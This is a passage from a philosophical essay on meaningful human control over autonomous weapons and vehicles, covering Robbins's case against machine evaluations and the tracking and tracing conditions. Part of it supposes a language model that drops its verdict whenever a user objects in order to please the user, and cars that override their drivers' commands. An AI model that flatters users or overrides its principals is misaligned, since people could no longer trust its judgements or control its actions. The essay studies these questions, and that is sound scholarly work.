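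Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who write on the ethics of computing, separate three roles that people attribute to machines. A machine may simply be among the causes of an outcome, it may act as a surrogate that carries out a task on someone's behalf, or it may be autonomous in the moral sense, choosing freely how to act. They think only the first two roles fit machines. A machine surrogate's actions can have serious moral consequences, but human intentions still guide it, whether it extends its user's will or makes a decision for her. A lawyer also acts as a surrogate for her client, but she can refuse an instruction that she thinks is wrong. She keeps her evaluative agency while using her operative agency on the client's behalf. The philosopher Fabio Tollon, who discusses these roles, argues that we should not call machines autonomous at all.

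"Autonomy" has several meanings, which is why Battaglia separates operational from moral autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) reports that roboticists usually mean the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, which a thermostat could do for decades. The paper defines agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" used loosely to cover whatever prompts a machine to act. An AI agent that can edit files and send emails but must ask for approval each time would then have considerable agency but little autonomy. Neither agency nor autonomy in these senses includes the ability to judge whether the emails should be sent. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on moral agency in world politics, says that moral agency requires "reflexive autonomy" and argues that artificial agents currently lack it.

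The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi uses the phrase "evaluative control" for something a little different, the control people have over their own beliefs and intentions. We come to believe something by settling whether it is true, and we come to intend something by settling whether to do it. We control furniture differently, by deciding where we want it and moving it there. Because a person's belief or intention is her answer to a question, it makes sense to ask for her reasons.

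Hieronymi's idea helps explain what is wrong with a rubber stamp. If the commander approves the strike on the launcher because the software recommended it and her shift is nearly over, she has settled the question of whether to press the button, and we can ask her why she did so. But she has not settled whether twenty deaths would be excessive. If someone asks her why they were acceptable, she has no answer of her own. Evaluative agency is a capacity that a person can leave unused, even when she is in a position to make the decision.

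*A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* raises a doubt about all these classifications by arguing that many of the capacities we associate with agents belong to relationships between people and technologies, and cannot be attributed to either side alone. Maps, radar and ultrasound machines help to produce the decisions people make with them. The commander's judgement would also depend on the drone. If its software counts six residents instead of twenty, she may reach a different verdict through no fault in her reasoning. This is a good reason not to think of evaluation as happening only inside a human head. But using a machine to count the deaths does not make it unclear whether anyone weighed them against the advantage.

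### Robbins's four arguments

In his dissertation, Robbins suggested that machines should not produce evaluative outputs with morally significant consequences, such as verdicts on whom to detain or shoot. Two years later, in a talk called *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, Robbins (2023) dropped the qualification about consequences and argued for restricting machines to descriptive outputs. A descriptive output presents how things are, such as that a mole is cancerous, while an evaluative output also implies something about how things ought to be, such as that a candidate is good. In an article also called *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) gives four arguments against letting machines produce evaluative outputs. He complains that writers on meaningful human control usually ask how people should control a machine before they have asked whether the machine should have the task.

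His practical argument is that nobody can find out how well a machine evaluates. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, explains what such checking involves. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, and after many biopsies doctors know how often it errs. Similarly, a win can show that a strange move in a game was good. But if hiring software rates someone as the best candidate and she later does well in the job, she may still have been a poor choice who happened to succeed, or the company may have rejected someone better. Members of a hiring committee can also reasonably disagree about which criteria should count. Likewise, no later test could show whether twenty deaths were excessive.

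Some checking is still possible. Almost everyone would agree that a commander may not destroy a full hospital to kill one soldier, so testers could reject any software that recommended it. In harder cases, they could compare the software's verdicts with those of experienced officers, but this would measure only agreement, and the officers might all be wrong. Some descriptive outputs are just as difficult to check. Robbins himself gives the example of software that would search social media for people at risk of becoming radicalised. He says it would be next to impossible to establish whether it made fewer false accusations than human analysts. So evaluative outputs are not always harder to check than descriptive ones.

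Nobody can measure how often hiring committees or commanders evaluate correctly either, which is a further problem for this argument. If that ruled out machines, it would seem to rule out people too. Robbins can answer that we assess human evaluations differently, by looking at the considerations behind them. The argument about efficacy therefore depends on another of his arguments, that machines cannot provide those considerations.

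Robbins observes that when people make a hire, we can examine which criteria they used, why they left others out, and who sat on the committee. We can't examine a machine-learning system's decision in the same way, because the system learns patterns from a large number of examples, and even its programmers cannot read those patterns off its internal settings. Tools such as LIME and SHAP help by estimating how much each piece of input contributed to a particular output. If a bank's software rejects a loan and the tool shows that the applicant's race weighed heavily, the bank can overrule the decision. But the software may instead have used the applicant's address and name, or some combination of details that nobody recognises as standing in for race.

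Robbins compares the explanations such tools produce to a translation from a language nobody can read, so nobody can check whether it is accurate. In another comparison, a company asks an outside committee to guess why its hiring committee chose someone, without talking to any of the members. He also cites an experiment in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning made classifications. Those who had SHAP explanations seemed confused by them and did no better than those without.

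Even an accurate explanation of this sort would be inadequate. Suppose the tool showed that a university's hiring software gave the most weight to how often other researchers had cited a candidate. The committee would then know what had determined the software's output, but not whether citations deserved that much weight. Robbins remarks that if a colleague had stressed citations, the others would ask her why they matter. This is his best argument, because people do demand that kind of justification from an evaluation.

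*What machines shouldn't do* also argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Robbins's talk linked this to accountability, since people cannot hold a machine morally accountable. A detailed record of the machine's workings would not change that. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes the technical task of reconstructing how a system reached an output from accountability, which requires a human being who must answer for the consequences. The commander could justify her reliance on the machine, much as Himmelreich's commander answers for the risk she took, but she could not explain why the deaths were acceptable if she had never considered them. Defenders of the dignity argument would add that someone owed the residents that consideration.

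Robbins's argument from moral agency supports the claim in his dissertation, which is about outputs with morally significant consequences, better than it supports his broader conclusion, a ban on every evaluative output. Software that grades apples or ranks holiday photographs evaluates them in some sense, and it is hard to see why that should require a moral agent.

The remaining argument is that machines should not be in a position to change our values. Robbins (2023), in *Recommending Ourselves to Death*, gives the example of YouTube, which altered its recommendation algorithm explicitly to "expand our tastes". What people then watch feeds back into later recommendations. Something similar could happen in an army. If officers saw software rate thousands of strikes as proportionate, they might gradually accept its standard of excessive harm, even though nobody had argued for that standard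 or chosen it. Engineers might then train the next version on those officers' decisions.

Teachers, friends and novels also change our values, often for the better. Robbins's worry must therefore be about changes that people cannot examine. That worry is reasonable, but descriptive outputs can cause such changes too. A system that only predicts which video a person will click on has a descriptive output, which anyone can check by seeing whether she clicks, yet it could reshape her tastes over several years. Restricting machines to descriptions would not prevent this, so people who want to protect their values must also consider how they use the descriptions.

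### Is "combatant" a description?

Robbins's proposal requires a workable line between describing and evaluating, but many of the words that armies use seem to do both. Classifying a man as a combatant partly describes what he is doing or which group he belongs to, but it also implies that his enemies may attack him. "Military objective", "threat" and "suspicious behaviour" also combine description and evaluation. A machine that may not apply any such word seems to be of little use for targeting, but one that may is already making some of the judgements that Robbins wants to reserve for people.

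The best reply is to split the classification in two. The machine identifies something that people can check without first agreeing on who may be attacked, and a person decides what follows from it. Robbins suggests an algorithm whose only task is to find groups of people with weapons. Its inputs are images, so humans can verify from them that the people are armed. A human would then decide whether they are soldiers, hunters, or villagers guarding their cattle. In his talk, Robbins described what is at stake as control over "what descriptive content grounds evaluative classifications".

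One way to test whether an output is descriptive enough for a machine is to imagine two officers who disagree about whether a man may be attacked. They could still agree that he is carrying a rifle, so that output passes. Agreeing that he is a combatant, however, would resolve at least part of their dispute. The test gives unclear results for some words, but it can still be useful.

The way engineers build a classifier can hide the value judgements in it. Suppose analysts label thousands of images as "combatant" or "civilian" and engineers train software on the labels. Labelling the images required value judgements, which the analysts perhaps made inconsistently. The software then applies those judgements to new people using patterns that nobody chose or can state, so no human has decided which facts make someone a combatant. Renaming the output "person of type A" would make it sound neutral,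 but it would still depend on the same value judgements.

Even the rifle detector depends on value judgements. Its designers have to decide how confident it must be before it reports a rifle. With a low threshold it will flag more farmers with shovels, and with a high one it will miss more armed men, so choosing a threshold requires a view about which error is worse. This is consistent with the reply to the objection, because people make that choice and can defend or change it. But it means that some of the evaluation takes place before the attack, when engineers choose categories, labels and thresholds. A commander who does not know what they chose may mistake a value judgement for a fact.

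### Machines that give reasons

The other objection is to Robbins's claim that contemporary AI cannot provide justifying considerations. Large language models, programs trained to produce text, can write a paragraph in support of almost any verdict. If a user asked whether to strike the launcher, such a program might mention the twenty residents, the launcher's lack of rockets, and the option of waiting. If the user then asked why the residents matter more than the launcher, it would produce a further answer. Robbins deals mainly with tools such as SHAP. He discusses generated text as a creative product, which succeeds if it serves the user's purpose and whose factual claims people should check, but text meant to justify a verdict raises a different problem.

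Such text might be evidence of what produced the verdict. Robbins's comparison with translation still applies, however, because the written reasons are a further output of the system and may sound convincing even if something else determined the verdict. Testers can check for this by changing a detail that should make no difference, such as the residents' nationality, and running the case again. If the verdict changes while the stated reasons stay the same, those reasons do not account for it. A system that passes many such tests deserves more trust, although it may still fail on a detail that nobody varied.

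The text might also serve as an argument, and then its origin matters much less, because a sound proof is sound whoever wrote it. If the program's output is that the launcher has no rockets left, the commander can send someone to check, and she can see for herself why it matters. Robbins objects in his dissertation that a person can assess a machine's reasons only if she already knows what good reasons would be. But if she knows that, he argues, engineers can write the criteria into an ordinary automated weapon under human control, without machine learning.

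Recognising a good reason is much easier than thinking of one, and this dilemma leaves that out. Chess commentators often have to look for the idea behind a computer's move, but once they find it, they can see that the move is good. Similarly, software might alert the commander to a pumping station, next to the launcher, that supplies a hospital. She had overlooked the station, but she needs no help to understand its importance. Engineers could not have listed every such fact in advance.

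When the commander uses the software like this, she is still doing the evaluating. Robbins's conclusion then survives in a weaker form: machines may propose reasons, but a person has to weigh them before anyone acts on the verdict. Weighing them takes real work. If the software sent her eighty recommendations a day, each with a well-written justification, and she signed them all, she would be no better placed than the supervisor of the border gun. Fluent reasons could even make her less careful than a bare score would, because with a bare score it is obvious that nobody has given a reason yet.

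A more ambitious version of the objection is that a machine that gives reasons is itself an evaluator. Nyholm denied responsible agency to cars because they cannot discuss their actions, a reason that does not apply to a program that can. The test on his functional approach is whether the system can understand criticism and defend or change its conduct on the basis of principles. Producing the right sentences is weak evidence of this ability. A program that abandons its verdict whenever a user objects, or argues equally well for either side on request, may only be pursuing the goal of satisfying the user. It would be better evidence if the same considerations governed its verdicts across many cases, including when nobody asked for reasons, and if it changed its verdicts only in response to good arguments.

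A machine that met this standard would cast doubt on Robbins's claim that machines lack the agency needed to evaluate, and it would supply the considerations he says are missing. His concern about values would remain, because a machine that evaluates well could still influence what people care about more than they would accept. The demand for someone to answer for the decision would also remain. An army might trust the machine's judgement about the launcher and still have good reason to want a commander who had made up her own mind.

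## What does it mean for a system to answer to human reasons?

A commander who makes up her own mind about a strike controls the drone that carries it out only if what the drone does depends on her judgement in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give an influential account of this dependence in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They thought engineers and policymakers were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant.

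Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands its capacities and their own responsibility for it. Both conditions adapt an older theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

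### Guidance control

Human actions have causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can still be responsible for what they do. Libertarians about free will think people have a special power to act independently of such causes. Sceptics think nobody has this power, so nobody is responsible. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if its causes fully explain it.

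Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory because it allows people to be responsible even when a machine makes part of a decision. For present-day compatibilists, responsibility depends on how the process behind an action works, and a machine can be part of that process. If responsibility depended instead on a uniquely human power, handing any part of a decision to a machine might seem to remove that responsibility.

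The theory comes from *Responsibility and Control*, a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it, meaning that the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way* that "mechanism" means little more than the way an action comes about. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and direct electrical stimulation of the brain is another.

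Responding to reasons involves both recognising them (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). A man with agoraphobia may see from his window that someone in the street needs help, and know that he ought to go out, but be unable to make himself do it. He is receptive to the reason but not reactive to it. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out how much of each capacity the theory demands:

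- Regular receptivity: there is a range of possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to act otherwise, the same kind of mechanism is at work, and she recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- Weak reactivity: there is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism is at work, the person recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and she acts otherwise for that reason.

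Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a good reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Something is wrong with the way she decides, and she fails the requirement that the reasons she recognises form an understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza require less for reactivity because they think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act otherwise can react to all of them. Many commentators have rejected this claim, and Fischer has since argued that the theory could survive without it.

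The mechanism must also be the person's own. If someone had secretly programmed her brain to respond well to reasons, her actions would still not be her own in this sense. Fischer thinks that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that she is relying on a random process, so she cannot blame the coin for the result.

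### Why the theory needs no power to do otherwise

Fischer argues that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done anything else. He uses two cases about driving a car to explain why. In the first, he turns right, although he could have turned left. In the second, he also turns right in the normal way, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about. If he had tried to go in any other direction, the car would have gone right anyway. He never tries, so the fault makes no difference to what happens.

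Fischer guides the car to the right in both cases, but he has the power to guide it elsewhere only in the ordinary case. He calls this extra power regulative control. Since he steers in exactly the same way with the faulty car, he concludes that he can be just as responsible for turning right, and that responsibility requires only guidance control.

A critic could reply that the driver of the faulty car still had an alternative, since he could have tried to turn left. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a case that removes even this option. An observer stands ready to interfere with a person's brain if she shows any inclination to choose differently. She never does, so the observer does nothing, and she decides for her own reasons. Perhaps she could still have shown a brief inclination to choose otherwise. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too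 slight to make her responsible.

The definitions of receptivity and reactivity refer to other possible situations only to establish what the actual mechanism is like, so they do not bring back the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, because it would break if it fell on a stone floor, even though the foam keeps it from falling. Similarly, the driver's way of deciding responds to reasons if it would have led him to decide differently had a child been standing on the right, even if the faulty steering would then have prevented him from carrying out that decision.

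This makes the theory easier to apply to autonomous systems, where a person often cannot change the outcome once the system is running. A commander who launches a weapon that she can't call back might still have guidance control over the attack. This leaves open whether she should also be able to intervene. The faulty car also shows why a theory about individual decisions is not enough. If a child had been standing on the right, the driver would have decided correctly and the car would still have hit the child, so it matters whether the machine responds to reasons as well as whether its user does.

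### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. To justify including external systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to the view that the human mind extends into tools and surroundings. This view is controversial, but their account may not need it. The person who tosses a coin makes an external object part of how she decides, and she is responsible for doing so whether or not the coin is part of her mind.

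To explain what it means for such a system to respond to reasons, they borrow an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal on television. You see Federer serve for the match and switch off, believing he has won. But rain had stopped play while you were making coffee, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won against Nadal. The real match later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and you had good reason for it, but you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

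Nozick concluded that a belief must follow the truth across different possible situations. He called this tracking, and described it with a pair of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different:

- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first apply this to a system that a soldier uses to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the fact if it would detect children whenever they were there and would not report any when there were none. They then require the system to track human reasons as well as facts. For an attack, one can write the tracking condition in the same form:

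- If the relevant human reasons had counted decisively against the attack, the system would not have carried it out.
- If the details had been different but the relevant reasons had still supported the attack, the system would still have carried it out.

The commander's reasons could change because the facts at the target change, as when children walk up to it. They could also change while the target stays the same, for instance if a ceasefire begins or she decides that the target no longer matters. A drone with perfect vision but no way of receiving her new decision would track the facts at the target but not her reasons.

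A record of correct results does not show that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and then classified new ones correctly. The program was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Testers can discover such a fault only by trying the system in situations where the feature that matters and the feature that usually accompanies it do not occur together.

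A system can also respond well to reasons in general but fail to respond to a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His way of deciding seems regular enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's account, yet Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him. One remedy they consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the actual reason against what she does.

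A blind spot like Tony's is strange in a person but would not be in a machine. A drone's software might recognise civilians reliably unless they are in wheelchairs, because its training images included nobody in a wheelchair. Its overall record could be excellent, but it would fail to recognise a man in a wheelchair beside the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the reasons relevant in the circumstances, so this drone would fail their condition on that occasion. The claim that reactivity to one reason brings reactivity to all is also much less plausible for machines, since a drone that turns back when its battery is low may have no means of turning back when soldiers surrender.

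Nobody can build a system that would respond correctly in every conceivable situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. For example, they expect a care robot to be more responsive to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. So the counterfactuals indicate what kind of evidence would count for or against control, but not how much is enough.

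Tracking does not require the machine to have evaluative agency. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature without understanding what temperature is, and a drone could track a commander's reasons without understanding why children matter. The system includes people and their surroundings as well as the machine. If an automated car cannot drive safely around cyclists, engineers might improve its software, but a city could also build a separate lane for the car. Either change would make the car's behaviour fit the human reason not to injure cyclists.

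The reasons must belong to human beings, but not necessarily to the operator. They could come from designers, legislators or others. People disagree about whose reasons should count, and about whether the system should follow the reasons that actually motivate the humans in question or the ones that really count for or against an action.

### The tracing condition

The tracing condition is a version of Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to his earlier choice to drink. If a stranger had drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to the stranger.

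In these examples, people make the earlier choices without machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case that does involve a machine, the collision-avoidance system, which steers an aircraft out of the path of another. Pilots can override the system, but by default they follow it in an emergency, when they may have only a split second to react. Before flying, a pilot should check whether the equipment will allow her to do what she ought to do, or have others check it. If she could have checked and didn't, she may be responsible for a collision that she could no longer prevent when it happened. But she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if she did her part and one of them didn't, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers must not make such checks impossible or too difficult.

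Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then define the condition. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold her responsible for how the system affects the world.

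A single person has to meet both requirements. If an engineer understands the machine but leaves responsibility for it to an officer, the engineer has little reason to act on a fault, and the officer may not know the fault exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing does more than identify someone to blame, because it also puts somebody in the chain who is able and motivated to prevent harm.

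Official procedures cannot guarantee that the tracing condition is met. An army can name a general as the person responsible for an autonomous weapon, but she also needs to know, among other things, how the weapon behaves around civilians, whether her staff can switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could take control of it. If she lacks the training to judge these matters, naming her does not satisfy the condition.

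### One drone under both conditions

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy a radar unit on a hill road. Children from a nearby village sometimes walk along the road, and the commander wants the drone to turn back if any are there. Engineers have tested the drone's software on similar roads in similar light, and it nearly always recognises children. The commander has seen the results, so she knows how often the software fails. She also knows that people will hold her responsible if it fails today. The drone finds the road empty and destroys the radar unit.

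Both conditions hold, so the commander is in control even if she never looks at a screen during the attack. The drone would almost certainly have turned back if children had been on the road, and it would still have attacked the radar unit if the unit had been a little further up the hill. The commander also understands the drone and her responsibility for using it.

Now suppose that the software has learned to recognise children by the bright clothes they wore in its training images. The commander has read about this fault in a test report but sends the drone anyway, hoping that no children will be there. Tracing still holds, because she knows what the drone can do and that she will have to answer for it. But tracking fails, because the drone would have attacked even if a child in a grey coat had been beside the radar unit. The road may again be empty, in which case the attack would harm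 no one only by luck.

In another version, the software recognises children well, whatever they wear, but only when there is no snow. It is July, so the drone would respond correctly to anything it is likely to encounter on the road, and the tracking condition is met. The engineers know about the problem with snow but assume that deciding when to use the drone is entirely up to the army. The commander accepts that she is responsible, but poor training has led her to believe that the drone works in all weather. Only the tracing condition fails, because no one both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for its use. The attack may go as well as it did when both conditions were met, but if the army keeps the drone until January, nobody is likely to stop the commander from using it in the snow.

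Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a responsibility gap arises when programmers and commanders divide knowledge and responsibility in this way. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's objection to such gaps applies here too, since whoever trained the commander badly may be to blame. Even so, the army ought to close the gap in control.

The drone could also satisfy both conditions and still do something terrible, so meaningful human control is not sufficient for acting well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. They argue that both tracking and tracing hold here, since the weapon responds to her bad reasons and she knows what she is doing. In the hill-road example, she would choose a drone that ignores children because she doesn't care whether it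 kills them.

This oddly implies that the commander who hopes there are no children on the road has less control than one who doesn't mind killing them. That makes some sense, because the callous commander gets exactly what she wants, while the hopeful one depends on luck. But it fits poorly with the requirement that a system respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The presence of a child is surely such a reason not to attack, whatever the commander thinks of it, so on that reading tracking fails for the callous commander too. Whether she has control therefore depends on whether the tracking condition is about her own reasons or the relevant moral ones.

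### From proximal to distal reasons

Even one person usually has several reasons for the same action. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) give the example of a car that steers right. The driver may want to steer right, to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early, and to do well at work the next day. Each of these explains the movement of the car. To say which of them a system responds to, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence its behaviour:

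- Proximal reasons concern the present manoeuvre, such as an intention to brake or steer right.
- More distal reasons include plans, such as driving home safely tonight.
- The most distal reasons are norms and values, such as traffic laws or the duty to help people injured in an accident.

The scale is continuous, and only the relative position of reasons on it matters. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect behaviour through more proximal ones. A plan to drive home influences the car through many intentions to turn, accelerate and brake. An intention can be proximal even if the machine responds slowly. A command from Earth to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but it still concerns a single manoeuvre.

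Different people tend to hold different kinds of reasons. The intention to brake usually belongs to a driver, whereas governments express their reasons through laws that constrain what drivers may plan. In a white paper on vehicles, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF also places legislation towards the distal end, together with limits on where and when a vehicle may drive itself. It places settings such as a low maximum speed and a longer distance from other traffic closer to the vehicle's movements. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are not strictly reasons, since people can intend or plan things they have good reason not to do, but he still finds the scale useful.

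Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale partly from the work of the traffic psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into operational control (such as steering and braking), tactical manoeuvres and strategic planning. They think his model is too undemanding as a definition of control over automated cars. A passenger who had only chosen the destination would count as in control, even if she didn't know how the car would get there or what it might hit. The model also treats human and artificial controllers alike, although only humans can be responsible for an accident.

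### Control with and without steering

In 2016, the driver of a Tesla Model S died when the car hit a lorry crossing the road. He was using Autopilot, a feature that could steer the car in some conditions but required him to watch the road and be ready to take over. The sensors had not recognised the lorry. Tesla argued that the car had worked within its known limits and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

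The tracing condition casts doubt on this defence. The driver may have had too little training or experience to supervise a partly automated car, and the name "Autopilot" may have led him to overestimate it. Manufacturers can know the limits of a car and its drivers, while using their terms and conditions to make drivers responsible for accidents. The people with the knowledge are then not the ones held responsible, as with the drone in the snow. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, add that a driver can be formally assigned control that is beyond a human being's mental abilities.

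How well the Tesla met the tracking condition depends on which of the driver's reasons one considers. It responded well to his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond to that plan. It failed to detect the lorry and had no way to tell that he wasn't ready to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better system could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he failed to react to the warnings.

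They conclude from this that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. They imagine Lucy, who distrusts automation and drives herself home in thick fog, unable to see a wrecked car in her lane. An ordinary car would move as she intended until it hit the wreck, but Lucy's car overrides her steering and swerves gently around it. This goes against her intention to keep going straight, but it is what she would have wanted if she had seen the wreck.

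A driver in fog with both hands on the wheel of an ordinary car certainly has guidance control over turning it, as Fischer does when he turns right. But she lacks control over whether she gets home safely, because the car's path doesn't depend on the fact that matters most to her plan. She may still be responsible for a crash if it was reckless to set out in the fog. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees, so they need not say that she has no meaningful control at all.

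A designer who is far away may have more meaningful control than someone close to the system. Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers around a hospital site. Its chief designer has limited its speed, kept it in a fenced lane away from pedestrians, and made it stop whenever a sensor fails. She knows what it can and cannot do, and accepts responsibility for it. The shuttle responds to her reasons for keeping people safe, even if she made those decisions two years ago and now lives in another country. Both conditions for meaningful human control are met, although nobody on board is steering. But her control has limits. If a passenger becomes ill and wants to get off between stops, the shuttle will respond to that reason only if she or someone else has provided for it.

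Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use two simple rules to illustrate how a car might respond to reasons at different points on the scale. The car follows a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that remain, it follows the most proximal. Under these rules, Lucy may steer as long as her steering is compatible with getting home safely. If the law banned manual driving in fog, she could not steer at all.

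Her neighbour John comes to the same wreck with his car driving itself. He knows that he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the car is still under human control when it overrides John, because it is responding to the people who made it a legal duty to help accident victims. They do not claim that cars should behave like this, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow.

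## Whose reasons should the system follow, and what if they conflict?

John's car makes him stop because he has a duty to help, although he wants to drive on. The callous commander's drone does what she wants, although she has good reason to want something else. Veluwenkamp thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous between these two designs because it does not specify whether a system should respond to motivating reasons, which move a person to act, or normative reasons, which count for or against the action.

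Motivating and normative reasons can differ even when little is at stake. In one of Veluwenkamp's examples, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida was, or about what the facts give them reason to do, as when someone thinks an insult is a reason to hit back. On an influential account, a motivating reason is a mental state that combines a belief with a desire, whereas most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts. An engineer therefore has to know whether the system should respond to what people think and want or to the facts that bear on what they ought to do.

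The proximity scale does not answer this question, because both kinds of reason occur at every point on it. A driver may wrongly believe that steering right will take her off the motorway, which is a reason close to her action, or that an early night will help her career, which is a more distant one.

### Motives or good reasons

According to Veluwenkamp, most writers on the tracking condition have had motivating reasons in mind. He quotes a 2018 paper on lorries in which Calvert and colleagues use "reasons" to mean "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior". This reading is attractive partly because a motive always belongs to somebody, so it is clear whose reasons the system is following.

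Suppose, though, that a general wants to empty a village by killing some of its inhabitants, and his drones do exactly what he wants. If we judge by his motives, the tracking is as good as it was for the callous commander, and a court that tried him for the killings would rely on his control to hold him answerable. But people who call for human control in order to protect civilians do not want drones that carry out an atrocity more reliably, and the general's control makes no one safer.

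Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must be about normative reasons rather than motives, because its plausibility comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, and that theory must be about normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. But she is not in control, because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop.

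This is convincing about the addict, but it does not show that the general lacks control. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a person can respond to good reasons, and the general can. He could recognise that the villagers' lives matter and call off the attack, and the drones would obey. Drones that ignored civilians and could not be recalled would be different, because after the launch no part of the system could respond to the villagers' presence. A stricter reading would require the system to actually hold back whenever the reasons against an attack are decisive. On that reading, the general has no meaningful control over drones that do whatever he says, which is hard to accept if meaningful control is supposed to make people answerable.

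Kozlovski (2025) objects in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a system that tracked only normative reasons would sometimes be intolerable. For example, a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. It does seem right for a car to refuse a passenger who wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. Kozlovski discusses a proposal by Siebert and colleagues to give each system an explicit "moral operational design domain", a set of moral boundaries that narrows the reasons it has to consider. A car's domain might rule out driving on lawns without restricting the passenger's choice of destination.

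Veluwenkamp could reply more simply that a person's right to run his own life is itself a normative reason for the car to do as he asks. This reason is stronger when he is choosing a destination than when he wants the car to drive through other people's flower beds. The reply seems correct, but it means that a system tracking normative reasons must often respond to what people want simply because they want it.

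### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

If the system should track normative reasons, it is harder to say who controls it. Veluwenkamp imagines an account on which a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Minimizing casualties is a good aim, but if the weapon kills someone unjustly, the account gives no way of telling who is responsible. He thinks an adequate account must ensure that the appropriate person is responsible and let us identify that person.

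His argument uses a distinction that the philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, you do not share my reason. An agent-neutral reason makes no such reference. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, anyone whose visit would produce as much has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because they all come from the aim of maximising happiness. Many of their opponents think that each person has a special reason not to steal, even when stealing would prevent more thefts by others.

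The argument then runs:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so the tracking condition cannot play this part.
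4. Therefore, the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

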